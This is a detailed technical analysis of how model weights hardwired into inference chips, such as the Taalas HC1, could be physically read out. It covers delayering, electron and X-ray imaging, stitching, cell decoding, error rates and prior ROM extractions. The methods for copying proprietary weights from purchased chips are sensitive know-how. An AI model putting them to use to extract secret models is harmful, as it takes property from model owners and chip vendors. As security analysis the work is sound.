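Halving the pixel width quadruples the number of pixels. At 5 nanometres, the image of the layer has 32.6 trillion pixels and takes 38 days to capture. At 4 nanometres, it has 51 trillion and takes 59 days. At one byte per pixel, the 10-nanometre images fill about 8 terabytes and the 5-nanometre images about 33. The weights to be recovered from them total about 4 gigabytes.

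Imaging takes additional time because the microscope has to capture each layer as a grid of overlapping pictures, called tiles, and move between them. If each tile is 10,000 by 10,000 pixels and overlaps its neighbours by a tenth, the overlap adds 23% to the number of pixels. With one second to move and settle before each tile, the total rises to about 13 days at 10 nanometres or 51 days at 5 nanometres. Refocusing and repeated shots would add more.

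The dwell time is the less certain assumption, because published values differ by a factor of more than a thousand. In a presentation about wafer inspection, ZEISS (2015) assumed 20 million pixels a second for a single beam, or 50 nanoseconds per pixel. A table in the University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) covers a chip 1.5 millimetres square at the 130 nm node. With pixels of about 10 nanometres and a dwell time of 100 microseconds per pixel, that chip takes almost 31 days. One HC1 layer would take about 30 years at the same rate.

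Imaging slowly reduces noise because a longer dwell time collects more electrons, but halving the noise takes roughly four times as long. Puschner and colleagues spent about 36 hours imaging a 28 nm chip with a single-beam SEM, for an evaluated area of 0.962 square millimetres. Their software still missed three of the ten changes on that chip, after finding all thirty on the three older ones, and they suggest less noisy images as one improvement. At that pace, an HC1 layer would take about three and a half years, or somewhat less if the images extended beyond the evaluated area. Faster imaging may be possible, since researchers with a square millimetre to cover have little reason to hurry, but the result suggests that a dwell time of 100 nanoseconds requires fast equipment and well-prepared samples.

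Poor sample preparation can spoil even slowly scanned images. Electrons from the beam collect in insulating material, an effect called charging, which changes the image's brightness and can bend straight lines. Residue from delayering makes charging worse. The best imaging settings differ between instruments, even for the same layer of the same chip, so operators have to find them by trial and error.

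### Many beams at once

A multi-beam SEM scans with many beams side by side. ZEISS's MultiSEM 706 has 91 beams and, by the company's figures, images a square centimetre with 3.5-nanometre pixels in about three hours. That is 8.2 trillion pixels, about as many as in an HC1 layer imaged with 10-nanometre pixels. At that pixel rate, the HC1 layer would take about three hours with 10-nanometre pixels, twelve hours with 5-nanometre pixels and a day with 3.5-nanometre pixels.

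These figures also support the assumed dwell time. Three hours with 91 beams works out to about 120 nanoseconds per pixel for each beam, including overheads. The instrument's minimum dwell time is 12.5 nanoseconds, but the much higher average suggests that users can seldom run it that fast, or that movement and other overheads take up much of the time.

ZEISS also shows an image of a real chip that a lab had delayered and polished. The image covers a hexagon 132 by 114 micrometres and took 1.5 seconds. Covering the HC1 die would take about 72,000 such images, or 30 hours of exposure. The sample holder takes pieces up to 10 by 10 centimetres, so the die would fit in one piece.

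With an instrument like this, imaging is no longer the slow part of a readout. It is harder to prepare 815 square millimetres well enough to make a day of imaging worthwhile.

### X-rays

X-rays pass through a chip, so they can image its layers without removing any. The sharpest images come from ptychography, which needs no lens. The instrument moves the sample through an X-ray beam in small, overlapping steps and records the pattern of scattered rays at each one. Software then works out which structure would produce all the patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

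The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports a resolution of 4 nanometres on a piece of a commercial chip, fine enough for the eight-line cell above. But the piece was less than 5 micrometres across, and researchers had to cut it out of the chip. According to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024), collecting the data took 40 hours. The HC1 would yield more than 41 million pieces of that size, and scanning them one after another would take about 190,000 years.

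Faster X-ray sources don't close this gap. The institute has since upgraded its synchrotron, the ring-shaped accelerator that produces the X-rays. Physics Today expected the upgrade to cut the 40 hours to one in theory, and *X-rays bring high-resolution brain mapping within reach* (Arrell, 2025) gives a gain of up to 100 times for brain tissue. Even with a hundredfold gain, scanning the HC1 would take almost 2,000 years. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), who set the record, also write in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that such methods lack the throughput for large-scale chip inspection. They propose using the regular, layered structure of chips to speed up the scans.

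Other X-ray instruments produce less sharp images but are more convenient. The Paul Scherrer Institute has imaged a 16 nm chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres, using a version of ptychography that doesn't require cutting a piece out of the chip. The US Department of Energy's *One Day's Work in an Hour* (2026) describes a microscope at Brookhaven National Laboratory that uses special lenses. It reached a resolution of about 6 nanometres in two-dimensional images of a chip specimen and under 20 nanometres in three dimensions, and it can produce a full three-dimensional image in about an hour.

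Labs without a synchrotron see even less detail, because commercial X-ray scanners typically resolve only 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre. At that resolution, an entire HC1 cell would be a blur. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes a better laboratory instrument, which imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip in just over 10 hours. The researchers calculate that a scan of under two hours would have given similar quality.

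| Method | Published result | Full HC1 die at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single-beam SEM, from the back | Evaluated area of 0.96 mm² on a 28 nm chip, about 36 hours (Puschner and colleagues) | About 3.5 years per layer |
| Multi-beam SEM | 1 cm² with 3.5 nm pixels, about 3 hours (ZEISS) | About 1 day per layer |
| X-ray ptychography | 4 nm resolution, piece under 5 µm across, 40 hours (Paul Scherrer Institute, Physics Today) | About 190,000 years for all layers |
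| Laboratory X-ray scanner | About 1,200 µm³ of a 130 nm chip, just over 10 hours | Almost 800 years for a slab 1 µm thick |

X-rays could still help with the preparatory work. A piece 5 micrometres across, cut from the HC1's ROM, would contain roughly 200 or more cells. A three-dimensional image of the piece could show how a cell connects to its lines, without damage from delayering. The analyst would then know which layers to expose on the next chip and what to look for in them.

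### Joining the tiles and stacking the layers

Imaging produces a grid of overlapping tiles for each layer, which software has to join into one picture. Hepp and colleagues mention up to 1,000 tiles per layer in ordinary work. Zhang, van der Wal and colleagues count about a million for a square centimetre at 4 nanometres, so an HC1 layer would have more than 8 million.

The software looks for matching points in the overlap between two tiles and calculates how far apart the tiles are. Some of these measurements will be wrong, and small errors add up. In the million-tile example, each tile is about 10 micrometres wide, so a row across the HC1 has about 2,850 tiles. If every seam were off by 1 nanometre in the same direction, the far end of the row would be almost 3 micrometres out of place, or about nine cells. Random errors of that size would largely cancel and leave a total error of about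 50 nanometres.

Zhang, van der Wal and colleagues therefore adjust all the positions together. Leaving out rotation, their method looks for the tile positions x that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ w_ab |x_a − x_b − t_ab|² + β Σ |x_i − s_i|²

Here t_ab is the measured offset between tiles a and b. The weight w_ab is the number of matching points used for that measurement, so measurements with more points count for more. The second term pulls tiles towards known reference positions s, and β sets how strongly. If the measurements around a tile conflict too much for a majority to agree, the system leaves the images out and requests new ones.

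Chips are especially prone to stitching errors because their patterns repeat. A row of parallel wires looks the same after a shift by one wire, so a wrong match between tiles can fit perfectly. Charging and drift of the sample stage make this more likely, because they put tiles further from where the software expects them. On a ROM array, a shift by one cell would assign every value in the tile to the wrong place. A tile 10 micrometres wide covers at least about 1,000 of the HC1's weights, so one bad seam corrupts far more weights than one speck of dust.

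Hardwired weights offer some protection against misaligned tiles, however, because their pattern doesn't repeat as the word lines and bit lines do. If the images show the features that store the values, an overlap of 1 by 10 micrometres contains about 100 cells in an irregular pattern, so a wrong match would be easy to spot. The analyst can also count the rows after joining the tiles. If an array designed with 2,048 rows has any other number, a tile has slipped.

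Even a correctly joined picture can be slightly distorted as a whole. When Puschner and colleagues joined their images, the rectangular chip became a slight trapezoid, so they had to correct the perspective as well as shift, rotate and scale the images to fit the design files.

Stacking overlays the finished images of neighbouring layers. The software picks anchor points that appear in both layers and warps one image until the points line up. Each small area has to line up with the same area in the next layer, but some distortion across the die can remain. To match a via to the right one of eight lines spaced 40 nanometres apart, the local error must stay below about 20 nanometres.

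## From images to a working model

The aligned images show only metal and insulator. Software has to turn them into billions of numbers and put each number in its place in the model. On a mask ROM, this means finding every memory cell, determining its value and working out which weight it represents. Fixed logic has no memory cells, so the analyst has to reconstruct the circuit and calculate the weights from it.

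### Finding and classifying the cells

Reverse engineers already have software that reads bits from photographs of small ROMs. Goodspeed's *A Mask ROM Bit Extraction Tool* describes a program in which the user draws a line along every row and column, and the software treats each crossing as the position of a bit. Older tools expected a perfect grid and had trouble with large images, where stitching errors push some bits slightly out of line. Nobody could draw the lines for an HC1 by hand, but software could fit a new grid to each tile, since the cell spacing should be the same across an array.

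The program then measures the brightness at each crossing and plots how many bits have each brightness. The plot usually has two peaks, one for the 0s and one for the 1s, and the user sets a threshold between them. Goodspeed found that a single pixel per bit is enough for most ROMs that store values in contacts or implants.

The distance between the peaks determines how many bits the software misreads. If noise spreads each peak into a bell curve with standard deviation σ and the threshold lies halfway between them, the software misreads about one bit in a thousand when the peaks are 6.2σ apart, and one in a million when they are 9.5σ apart. Scanning four times as slowly halves the noise, which would increase a separation of 6.2σ to 12.4σ and leave two or three errors in 8 billion cells. The error rate would be higher in real images, because dirt and damage don't follow a bell curve.

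A threshold is also not enough when a cell has more than two states. The Pentium II has a ROM in which neighbouring rows share merged contacts, so a cell can look four different ways. As pbx.sh explains, a visible contact shows only that at least one of the two rows has its bit set, so the software has to examine the contact's edges to find out which. The HC1 may pose the same problem, since Taalas's ROM filing describes neighbouring cells that share connections. The extraction software would then have to compare each cell with a set of reference shapes, perhaps 16, and take the neighbouring cells into account.

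Images can sometimes be read before they are joined. Lanieri (2019), in *Reverse engineering and analytic code extraction*, read a ROM of about 1.7 million bits from a high-security chip whose lowest metal layer held the data. A script converted each picture to black and white, located the bit lines from the positions of the black shapes, and scanned along each line, writing a 0 where it found metal and a 1 where it didn't. A second script joined the grids of bits by matching the values in the overlaps, which covered about 20% of each picture. Joining the grids instead of the images could work well for weights, because their irregular pattern makes a false match unlikely and a grid of values is thousands of times smaller than the image it came from.

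Machine learning can identify shapes that simple thresholds cannot, but it needs many images with the features already labelled. Karadağ and colleagues found that a program trained on one chip often does poorly on another, because materials, feature shapes and imaging conditions differ. They expect that people will still have to correct the results, and suggest that software should report its confidence and flag uncertain results for a person to check. If it flagged one HC1 cell in 100,000, a person would have to check 80,000 cells, which would take about 111 hours at five seconds each. At one in 1,000, checking would take more than five working years.

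### Undoing the order of the layout

The classified cells form a grid in physical order, which may differ from the order in which the chip uses them. In Lanieri's ROM, selecting one row activated 2,176 bit lines, but the chip had only 34 outputs. Each output picked one bit from a block of 64, so adjacent bits in a block belonged to different data words. The circuit also inverted some outputs.

Lanieri solved this by reverse engineering the circuits around the array. Uneven delayering had hidden some vias in those circuits, but the connections followed a repeating pattern, so Lanieri could infer the missing ones. Lanieri then described the circuits in a hardware simulator, loaded the bits and read every address. The simulated ROM produced its contents in the correct order, although they were still encrypted.

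Another approach is to guess the bit order and check whether the result makes sense. According to Goodspeed, a program called Zorrom tries many ways of flipping, rotating and regrouping the bits until the output matches an expected pattern, such as an instruction that programs for that chip normally begin with. It works on roughly half of the ROMs people try. *A Disassembler for ROM Recovery* (Goodspeed, 2025) presents a more general test that grades how plausible the decoded bits are as a program.

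Weights contain no instructions, so a wrong order doesn't produce an obviously illegal result. A matrix with shuffled rows still contains the same numbers. Simulating the address circuits is therefore more dependable for a hardwired model, and the analyst needs to do it only once for each base die, unless the designer deliberately changes the order between models.

The order may also be simpler than in a conventional ROM. An ordinary processor reads a few bytes at a time, so its ROM has to select a few bits from a long row. A circuit that multiplies a whole matrix can use the entire row at once. In Pai's array, every column delivers its weight in parallel when the chip reads a row. Each row then corresponds to one input and each column to one output, and the reverse engineer still has to work out which input and output those are.

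### A small ternary example

Take a ternary array like Pai's with three rows and four columns. Each column has a plus line and a minus line, and the images show which of them, if either, each cell's via connects to:

| Position in the image | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | None | Minus | Plus | None |
| Middle row | Plus | None | Minus | Plus |
| Bottom row | Minus | Plus | None | Plus |

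Plus means +1, minus means −1 and no connection means 0. Suppose the analyst traces the word lines and finds that input 1 drives the middle row, input 2 the top row and input 3 the bottom row. The four columns produce outputs 1 to 4 from left to right. In the correct order, the weights are:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Input 2 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
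| Input 3 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

If the inputs are 2, 5 and 3, the array computes:

output 1 = 2 − 3 = −1

output 2 = −5 + 3 = −2

output 3 = −2 + 5 = 3

output 4 = 2 + 3 = 5

If delayering destroyed the via in the top row of column 3, the software would read that weight as 0 instead of +1, and output 3 would be −2 instead of 3. The other three outputs wouldn't change. In a real model, where one output may be a sum of 4,096 products, losing one product would usually matter much less.

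An error in the row order does more damage. If the analyst had kept the rows in the order they appear in the image, with the top row as input 1, the outputs would have been 2, 1, −3 and 8. All four would have been wrong, even though the software read every cell correctly.

### Recovering constants from fixed logic

For fixed logic, software first segments each image, labeling every part as wire, via, transistor or background. The next step is gate recognition. Chip designers build most logic from a library of standard cells, which are small ready-made layouts for common gates, so software can search for copies of each layout. Karadağ and colleagues also describe methods that identify individual transistors and work out which gate they form. Tracing the wires and vias between the gates then gives the netlist.

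The analyst still has to find the weights in the netlist. In Li's design, the circuit that multiplies by 0.375 adds a quarter of its input to an eighth of it. The analyst can recover the constant by recognising the adder and checking how far each copy of the input is shifted, or by simulating the circuit and dividing the output by the input. With an input of 8, the circuit adds 2 and 1 to give 3, and 3 divided by 8 is 0.375.

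Simulation also works when design software has merged the circuits for many weights. If a block adds up 4,096 products, the analyst can set one input to 1 and the rest to 0, and the output is that input's weight (scaled up if the weight is a fraction). The analyst can repeat this for each input to get all 4,096 weights without knowing which gates belong to which weight. Karadağ and colleagues list related methods, including tests with a single active input and fitting coefficients to a circuit's behaviour. The analyst still has to find the block's boundaries, and the netlist has to be correct.

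Merging makes mistakes in the netlist more damaging. A chip can compute 3x by adding 2x and x, and 6x by shifting that result one place. Design software would tend to build one adder for 3x and use it for every weight of 3 or 6 that applies to the same input. In a language model, thousands of weights may apply to the same input, so a single misread connection in that adder could corrupt hundreds of them.

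Even without merging, software must read more features correctly for each weight than it would in a ROM. Li's unit for one weight has 243 gates. If software misreads one gate in a million, and any misread gate spoils the weight, about one weight in 4,100 will be wrong, or roughly 270,000 in a model with 1.1 billion weights. A ROM with one feature per weight would have 1,100 errors at the same rate.

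A repetitive array also lets the software look for the same few shapes in predictable places, and a damaged cell affects only its own weight. In irregular logic, every gate can have different neighbours, and a broken wire may change a circuit far away. Most published methods for analysing netlists would handle such errors poorly, since Karadağ and colleagues found that almost all of them assume an error-free netlist. Some were also tested only on circuits that design software had not optimised.

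Li has published code for a small prototype network with 16,384 weights in fixed logic. The network was too large for its target FPGA, but design software did produce a complete circuit. Researchers could test constant recovery on that circuit by adding errors to it and counting how many of the known weights they get back.

### From a list of values to a model

The weights of a language model form matrices, and a working copy needs each matrix to have the right dimensions and be in the right place. Reconstructing them is easiest when the architecture is public. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with seven large matrices each, and these 224 matrices hold 6.98 billion weights. The three largest in every layer measure 14,336 by 4,096. The analyst can look for groups of arrays whose totals match these figures, and a group that is one row short must contain an error.

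A matrix is usually too large for one array, so the chip's designers cut it into tiles. Pai's program fills incomplete tiles with zeros, which appear on the chip as cells without a connection. Someone decoding the images can use these cells to detect errors, because any connection found there must be a misread. Pai uses the same test to check masks against the original model before manufacture.

If the architecture is secret, the analyst may be able to infer some of it from the chip. A structure that repeats 32 times suggests 32 layers, and the sizes of the arrays suggest the matrix dimensions. The wiring between blocks shows which results feed into which calculations. On the HC1, the two model-specific layers reportedly set some of this routing as well as the weights, so the analyst would have to separate the two kinds of pattern. The base die also narrows the possibilities, because its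 fixed circuits support only certain architectures.

Statistics can help work out which weight each cell pattern represents. Weights in a trained matrix tend to cluster around zero, with roughly as many positive as negative ones. Suppose a chip uses evenly spaced whole numbers from −7 to 7, which take up 15 of the 16 patterns in a four-bit cell. The most common pattern is then probably 0. The next two, with nearly equal counts, are probably +1 and −1, and so on out to the rarest pair. Only the signs within the seven pairs remain unknown, which leaves 2⁷ = 128 possibilities instead of 21 trillion. This wouldn't work as neatly for formats with uneven steps or for the HC1's mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights, but it would still rule out most possibilities.

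Part of the order doesn't matter. The three largest matrices in a Llama layer work with 14,336 intermediate values, and an analyst can number these values in any order as long as all three matrices use the same numbering. The model then computes the same result, apart from tiny rounding differences.

The scales that turn the small stored numbers back into real weights may be in another part of the chip. If they are in a separate ROM, the analyst can read it in the same way. If they are missing, the difficulty of recovering them depends on how many there are. A Llama-sized model with one scale per matrix would have only 224, and the analyst should be able to adjust them until the copy's outputs match those of an intact chip. A model with one scale for every 32 weights has about 250 million, and estimating that many from the outputs would be closer to training a model.

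The embeddings and the output layer may not be in the chip's ROM either. In Li's design, for example, the host computer holds the embeddings. The computer's owner can probably copy any table stored there, since it is ordinary data. The normalization values are few enough to estimate from the model's outputs if necessary. If the secret model was trained further from an open one, the open model's weights would be a good starting point for anything missing.

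### The HC1 as an answer key

The HC1's weights are public, so an analyst who takes the chip apart already knows roughly what the images should contain. Comparing the images with the weights could reveal how Taalas's cells encode values and where the chip keeps each matrix, though nobody has publicly tried this. Both findings would help someone later read a secret model from a chip with the same base die.

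The analyst would begin by rounding Meta's 16-bit weights to 3-bit and 6-bit values. They could then match rows of the chip to rows of the file by counting how often each pattern occurs in a row, which doesn't require knowing the order of the cells. A row with thousands of weights has a fairly distinctive set of counts. Once enough rows were matched, the analyst could work out the order of the columns and the value of each pattern. Pai's test chip would suit a small trial, since all 64 of its rows are different.

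The HC1 could also supply training images. Only four publications in the survey by Karadağ and colleagues cover chips at 22 nm or below, and researchers rarely publish their images, so labelled images of a 6 nm chip are scarce. Aligning images of an HC1 with Meta's file would label up to 8 billion cells automatically. Software trained on these images would have a good chance of working on another chip with the same cells, because the shapes and materials would be the same and the lab could reuse its preparation and imaging settings.

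Finally, the comparison would show how often the software misreads weights. Some mismatches would come from rounding, as Pai's comparison with Microsoft's model showed, but these should affect weights close to the boundary between two values. A mismatch in a weight well inside the range for one value is more likely to be a misread, so the analyst could estimate the error rate using only weights that are far from a boundary.

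All this depends on how closely the HC1 matches Meta's file. Taalas may have trained the model further after reducing its precision. Some quantization methods also multiply the matrices by a rotation that spreads out unusually large values, then correct for it elsewhere. The chip would then behave much like Llama 3.1 8B, but few of its weights would match those in the file. An analyst might guess a standard rotation but would struggle to undo further training.

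The key also works only for chips with the same design. In February 2026, heise online reported that Taalas planned a second, medium-sized model on the HC1 platform, so the company intends to reuse the base die. Its next platform, HC2, will probably have a new cell, because it is meant to pack weights more densely and use a different number format. AMD may change the design again. In November, LeMagIT's *Puces IA : AMD consolide son offre avec les puces de Taalas* (2026) noted that it was still unknown how AMD would combine the technology with its other products.

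A new base die would make the HC1 key obsolete, but selling an open model and a secret one on that die could provide a new key, because anyone who can buy the open version can use it to learn the layout. This seems quite likely to happen, since Taalas has concentrated on open models so far, unless a supplier insists on a base die that no open model uses.

### How many errors to expect

If a chip has N weights and the software misreads each with probability ε, the expected number of errors is N × ε. With 8 billion weights and one error in a million:

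8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000

Reading several chips and taking the majority value reduces this sharply. With three chips, the majority is wrong if exactly two readings are wrong, which has probability 3ε²(1 − ε), or if all three are, which has probability ε³. Together:

3ε² − 2ε³

For an error rate of one in a million, this is about three in a trillion, so the expected number of errors in the whole model falls from 8,000 to 0.024.

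The formula assumes that errors on different chips are independent. Dust and scratches mostly are, since they land in different places. But a shape that the microscope can't resolve, or that the software has learned wrongly, will cause the same error every time. The last column of the table assumes that a tenth of the errors recur on all three chips:

| Misread rate per weight | Errors with one chip | Majority of three, independent errors | Majority of three, a tenth recurring |
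|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 2.4 million | About 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 240 | About 80,000 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 0.024 | About 800 |

Once ordinary errors are rare, analyzing more chips hardly helps, because the errors that recur across chips remain. The analyst has to find their cause, and a chip with known weights would make that much easier.

For cells that can hold more than two values, the formula slightly overestimates the error rate, because two wrong readings can outvote a correct one only if they agree. If all three readings differ, there is no majority, and the software can mark the cell for inspection.

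Visible damage is easier to deal with than a misread, because the software can identify which values are missing. If each of the roughly 22,000 dusty spots expected on one HC1 layer hid four weights, 88,000 weights would be missing from one chip, but only about one would be missing from both of two chips. Photographing the same chip again can remove noise and some imaging faults but can't restore a lost via. Goodspeed's published data for the MYK82, a chip from a US government encryption card, includes repeat photographs for correcting errors.

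Correcting the last few errors can take up much of the work on a program ROM. Goodspeed's *GameBoy ROM Tutorial* uses the small ROM of Nintendo's handheld console partly so that beginners won't spend weeks on minor bit errors. A language model has too many weights to correct this carefully, but it may not need to be error-free.

### How many errors a copy can tolerate

If one bit of a 256-bit cryptographic key is wrong, a message decrypted with it comes out as noise, with no sign that the other 255 bits are right. But the key is short enough that an analyst who suspects a single error can try all 256 possible corrections. For two errors there are 32,640 combinations, which a computer can also test almost instantly.

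Nobody could search 8 billion weights like this, but a model doesn't depend on every weight being exact. Quantization already changes nearly all of them. Suppose again that the weights are whole numbers from −7 to 7. Rounding moves a weight by up to half a step, and the average squared change is 1/12 of a squared step, or about 0.083. A misread that gives a random value is much worse, with an average squared change of about 25 if the true weights have a standard deviation of 2.5 steps. But it affects only a fraction ε of the weights:

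added error / rounding error = 25ε / 0.083 = 300ε

At one misread in a million, the misreads add 0.03% to the rounding error that the designer has already accepted. At one in 10,000 they add 3%, and at about one in 300 they add as much error as the rounding itself. This suggests that a copy with 8,000 random errors would be practically as good as the original, and that even 800,000 might be hard to notice.

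That estimate treats all weights as equally important, which they aren't. Researchers have found language models that output gibberish when one particular weight is set to zero. But they searched for such weights, while dust and noise cause misreads at random. If a model had 1,000 critical weights, the chance that 8,000 random misreads would include any of them is about one in 1,000. Recurring errors are more worrying because the most important weights may be among the largest, whose patterns are rare, and software with few examples of a pattern is more likely to misread it consistently.

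The way a chip stores its numbers also limits the damage from a misread. In the example above, a misread can move a weight by no more than 14 steps. In the 16-bit format of Meta's file, by contrast, one wrong bit in the exponent can multiply a weight by 2¹²⁸, so an experiment that flips random bits in such a file can make a model look very fragile.

Scales don't have this protection. In the common standard with one 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, the scale is an exponent, so one wrong bit can make all 32 weights enormous or practically zero. With 250 million scales and one wrong bit in a million, about 2,000 scales would be wrong. The worst errors would be easy to find, because the scales within a matrix normally lie in a narrow range. Still, it would make sense to use more chips to read the scales than to read the weights.

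Pai found that 98.5% of the values match between the two releases of Microsoft's model. Pai calls the rounded version a "near twin" of the model but doesn't report how well it performs, so the figure doesn't show how many errors a model can tolerate. The differences are also mild, in weights that were already close to a rounding boundary. Random errors in 1.5% of the weights read from a chip could do much more harm.

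Anyone can measure how well Llama 3.1 8B tolerates errors in its weights by quantizing Meta's file, changing weights at random at various rates and running standard tests on the result. This requires no chip or microscope. Repeating the tests with errors only in the rarest values, or in whole rows, would show which readout errors do the most harm.

### Testing the copy against an intact chip

The best test of a copy is to compare it with a working chip, and a customer with enough chips can keep some running while taking others apart. The analyst gives the copy and the chip the same text and compares the next token each one predicts. If the tokens differ, the analyst continues both from the chip's token, so that one disagreement doesn't make everything after it different.

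At 17,000 tokens a second, the HC1 produces a million tokens in about a minute, which is fast enough to test the copy against it very thoroughly. If the copy agreed on all million, the true rate of disagreement for text of that kind would be below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. The test text has to be varied because a wrong weight may matter only for a certain language or subject.

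Some disagreements may come from rounding rather than misread weights. A GPU may round intermediate results differently from the chip, which can change the prediction when two tokens have almost the same score. The analyst can avoid this by reproducing the chip's arithmetic exactly, which is possible in principle because Taalas's circuits are fully digital. Pai uses this kind of exact comparison during design, requiring identical whole numbers from a standard software version of each calculation, two simplified models of the hardware and a simulation of the circuit. An analyst could set up similar comparisons using the circuits recovered from the fixed layers.

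Large decoding mistakes would be obvious immediately. A copy with shuffled rows or reversed signs in an important matrix would probably produce nonsense, and the analyst could try another arrangement and retest. A few scattered misreads are harder to trace, because the analyst can't tell from a wrong token which of the 8 billion weights caused it.

In Li's design, the host computer does part of the work for every layer, so the chip has to send it intermediate results. The analyst could compare these with the copy's results one layer at a time, starting with the first. If a single number differed, the error would probably be among the few thousand weights that contribute to it, and the analyst could recheck those cells in the images. On a chip that returns only finished tokens, the analyst would have to rely on overall agreement, or correct the remaining differences by training the copy on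 the chip's answers.

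## What has already been read out of chips

Reverse engineers have read mask ROMs with microscopes for decades. *Reverse engineering Flash EEPROM memories using Scanning Electron Microscopy* (Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods, 2016) cites a 1999 paper in which Oliver Kömmerling and Markus Kuhn revealed the contents of a mask ROM with a chemical stain and a microscope. According to the 2016 paper, experts since then haven't considered such memories secure unless their contents are at least obfuscated, and preferably encrypted.

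The largest memory in the published cases below holds about 1.7 million bits, while the HC1 language-model chip holds roughly 32 billion. Other well-known cases involved reading electrical charge, reconstructing a circuit or comparing a chip with its design files, so they are weaker evidence of how hard it would be to read hardwired weights.

### Programs in mask ROM

The clearest evidence on accuracy comes from IOActive's *Bits to Binary to Bootloader to Glitch* (2024), which describes how the security company physically read a 16-kilobyte ROM, about 131,000 bits, from a chip. A known weakness also let the team copy the ROM through the chip's debugging connection and check the physical readout against that copy.

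The team ground the chip down with a polishing turntable and a handheld jig until a pattern appeared under an optical microscope. The bits were tungsten plugs, which looked like white dots. An electron microscope gave much better contrast, but filtering the optical images in Photoshop made them nearly as good. The team could see at a glance that ones and zeros were unevenly distributed, which ruled out encryption. The address circuits repeated exactly along the array, so the manufacturer hadn't scrambled the data either.

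The team still had to work out the order in which the chip reads the bits. The electrical copy ended in a long run of zeros followed by the bytes 01 and 05, probably a checksum. In binary, these two bytes contain only three ones. The team found the three matching dots at the end of the array, and the dots' positions showed how the rows and columns ran. The finished readout matched the electrical copy completely.

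A perfect readout of 131,000 bits doesn't rule out a fair number of errors in a larger memory. If the true error rate were one in 44,000, a readout of this size would still be perfect about one time in twenty. At that rate, 8 billion weights would contain about 180,000 errors, which a language model could probably tolerate if they were scattered at random.

The chip must also have been fairly old. An optical microscope can't separate features much less than 200 nanometres apart, and an entire HC1 cell is at most about 320 nanometres wide.

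The microcode researchers described earlier worked on a more complex chip, AMD's Sempron 3100+, a PC processor from 2004. Its mask ROM holds microcode, the small internal programs that a processor runs to carry out its more complicated instructions. The researchers chose this model because its 130 nm process gave it the largest features in its family. They found the ROM when they reached the seventh layer. It had three blocks of 30 kilobytes each, or about 740,000 bits in total, and every cell had a via on either its left or its right. They used open-source software to convert the via positions into ones and zeros.

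Putting the bits in order took more work than reading them. The address circuits ran through several layers, and the researchers considered it infeasible to expose and image them all. In follow-up work, they instead made a working processor run the ROM's instructions one small group at a time and recorded how each group changed the numbers in the processor's registers. They also simulated the effects of the groups they had read from the images. When a recorded effect matched a simulated one, they knew which address belonged to which place on the chip.

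The researchers found 54 such matches, which were enough to work out the shuffling rules for all but the last 256 of the 3,840 groups. They reconstructed the rest by hand. Dust made parts of the images unreadable. The researchers also expected some bit errors but didn't report a rate.

This method would be difficult to transfer to the HC1, because nearly all the weights of a language model contribute to every token, whereas a group of microcode instructions has its own visible effect. The method could work better on a chip like Li's, which sends intermediate results to a host computer.

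The largest of these readouts is Lanieri's, of a ROM whose four banks hold 1.67 million bits in total. Lanieri's thesis gives the total as 104 kilobytes, half as much, apparently because it counts one bank of each size instead of two. The extraction took less than three months at Texplained, a French hardware security company. Lanieri keeps the chip's name and manufacturer secret and doesn't give a process node or an error rate.

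Errors in this readout are hard to notice because the data is encrypted and looks random whether or not it is correct. Lanieri's simulation is good evidence that the address circuits are right but provides little evidence about individual bits.

The encryption also created a second, larger job of finding the decryption circuit. Design software had scattered the circuit among the processor's other logic, leaving no obvious block to look for, so Lanieri's colleagues had to recover the netlist of the entire processor, and the processor was particularly large. When Lanieri finished the thesis, they had processed all the images and were close to identifying the last standard cells. Lanieri expected them to have the decryption logic within a month.

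### Values stored as charge or damage

Flash memory stores each bit as electrons trapped on an isolated piece of conductor inside a transistor. The charge changes the voltage at which the transistor switches on. A cell looks the same in an ordinary image whether it holds a 0 or a 1, so designers have used flash to protect secrets from reverse engineers.

Courbon and colleagues made the charge visible with an SEM. Working from the back of the chip, they ground the silicon down to about 20 micrometres, then dissolved the rest with a chemical that attacks silicon about 5,000 times faster than the oxide beneath the trapped charge. This left the oxide, only 10 nanometres thick, intact. With the right microscope settings, charged and uncharged cells differed in brightness, an effect called passive voltage contrast.

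They tried the method on three chips. On a 350 nm microcontroller loaded with a known test pattern, they could clearly tell the cells apart. One image covering 640 bytes took 9.5 seconds, so they calculated that imaging the full 32 kilobytes would take about 8 minutes. The method also worked on a 210 nm smart-card chip. On the third chip, whose more compact cells have one transistor instead of two, they saw some variation in charge but couldn't easily distinguish the values. They didn't measure an error rate for a whole memory.

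Imaging can erase the stored data because the electron beam changes the charge in the cells. On the 210 nm chip, all the cells looked alike after too many passes. The problem is worse in newer chips because they store under a thousand electrons per bit, compared with about 100,000 in old ones. A via in a mask ROM keeps its value until someone physically removes it, so an analyst can photograph it as many times as necessary.

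Antifuses can be written only once, which puts them between flash and mask ROM. An antifuse contains a very thin insulating layer, and the chip writes to it by applying a voltage high enough to break through that layer. Manufacturers use antifuses for small amounts of data, such as serial numbers and encryption keys. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) refuted vendors' long-standing claim that antifuses are much harder to read than flash or mask ROM.

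Zonenberg and colleagues attacked the RP2350, a small processor from the British company Raspberry Pi, which had invited hackers to attack it. They again used passive voltage contrast, but with a focused ion beam instead of an electron beam. Adjacent rows of this memory share metal contacts, so the basic attack shows only the bitwise OR of two bits. If the result is 0, both bits are 0. If it is 1, at least one of them is 1, but the image doesn't show which. For random data, this gives about 0.8 bits of information out of the 2 stored in each pair. They also identified several possible ways to separate the rows.

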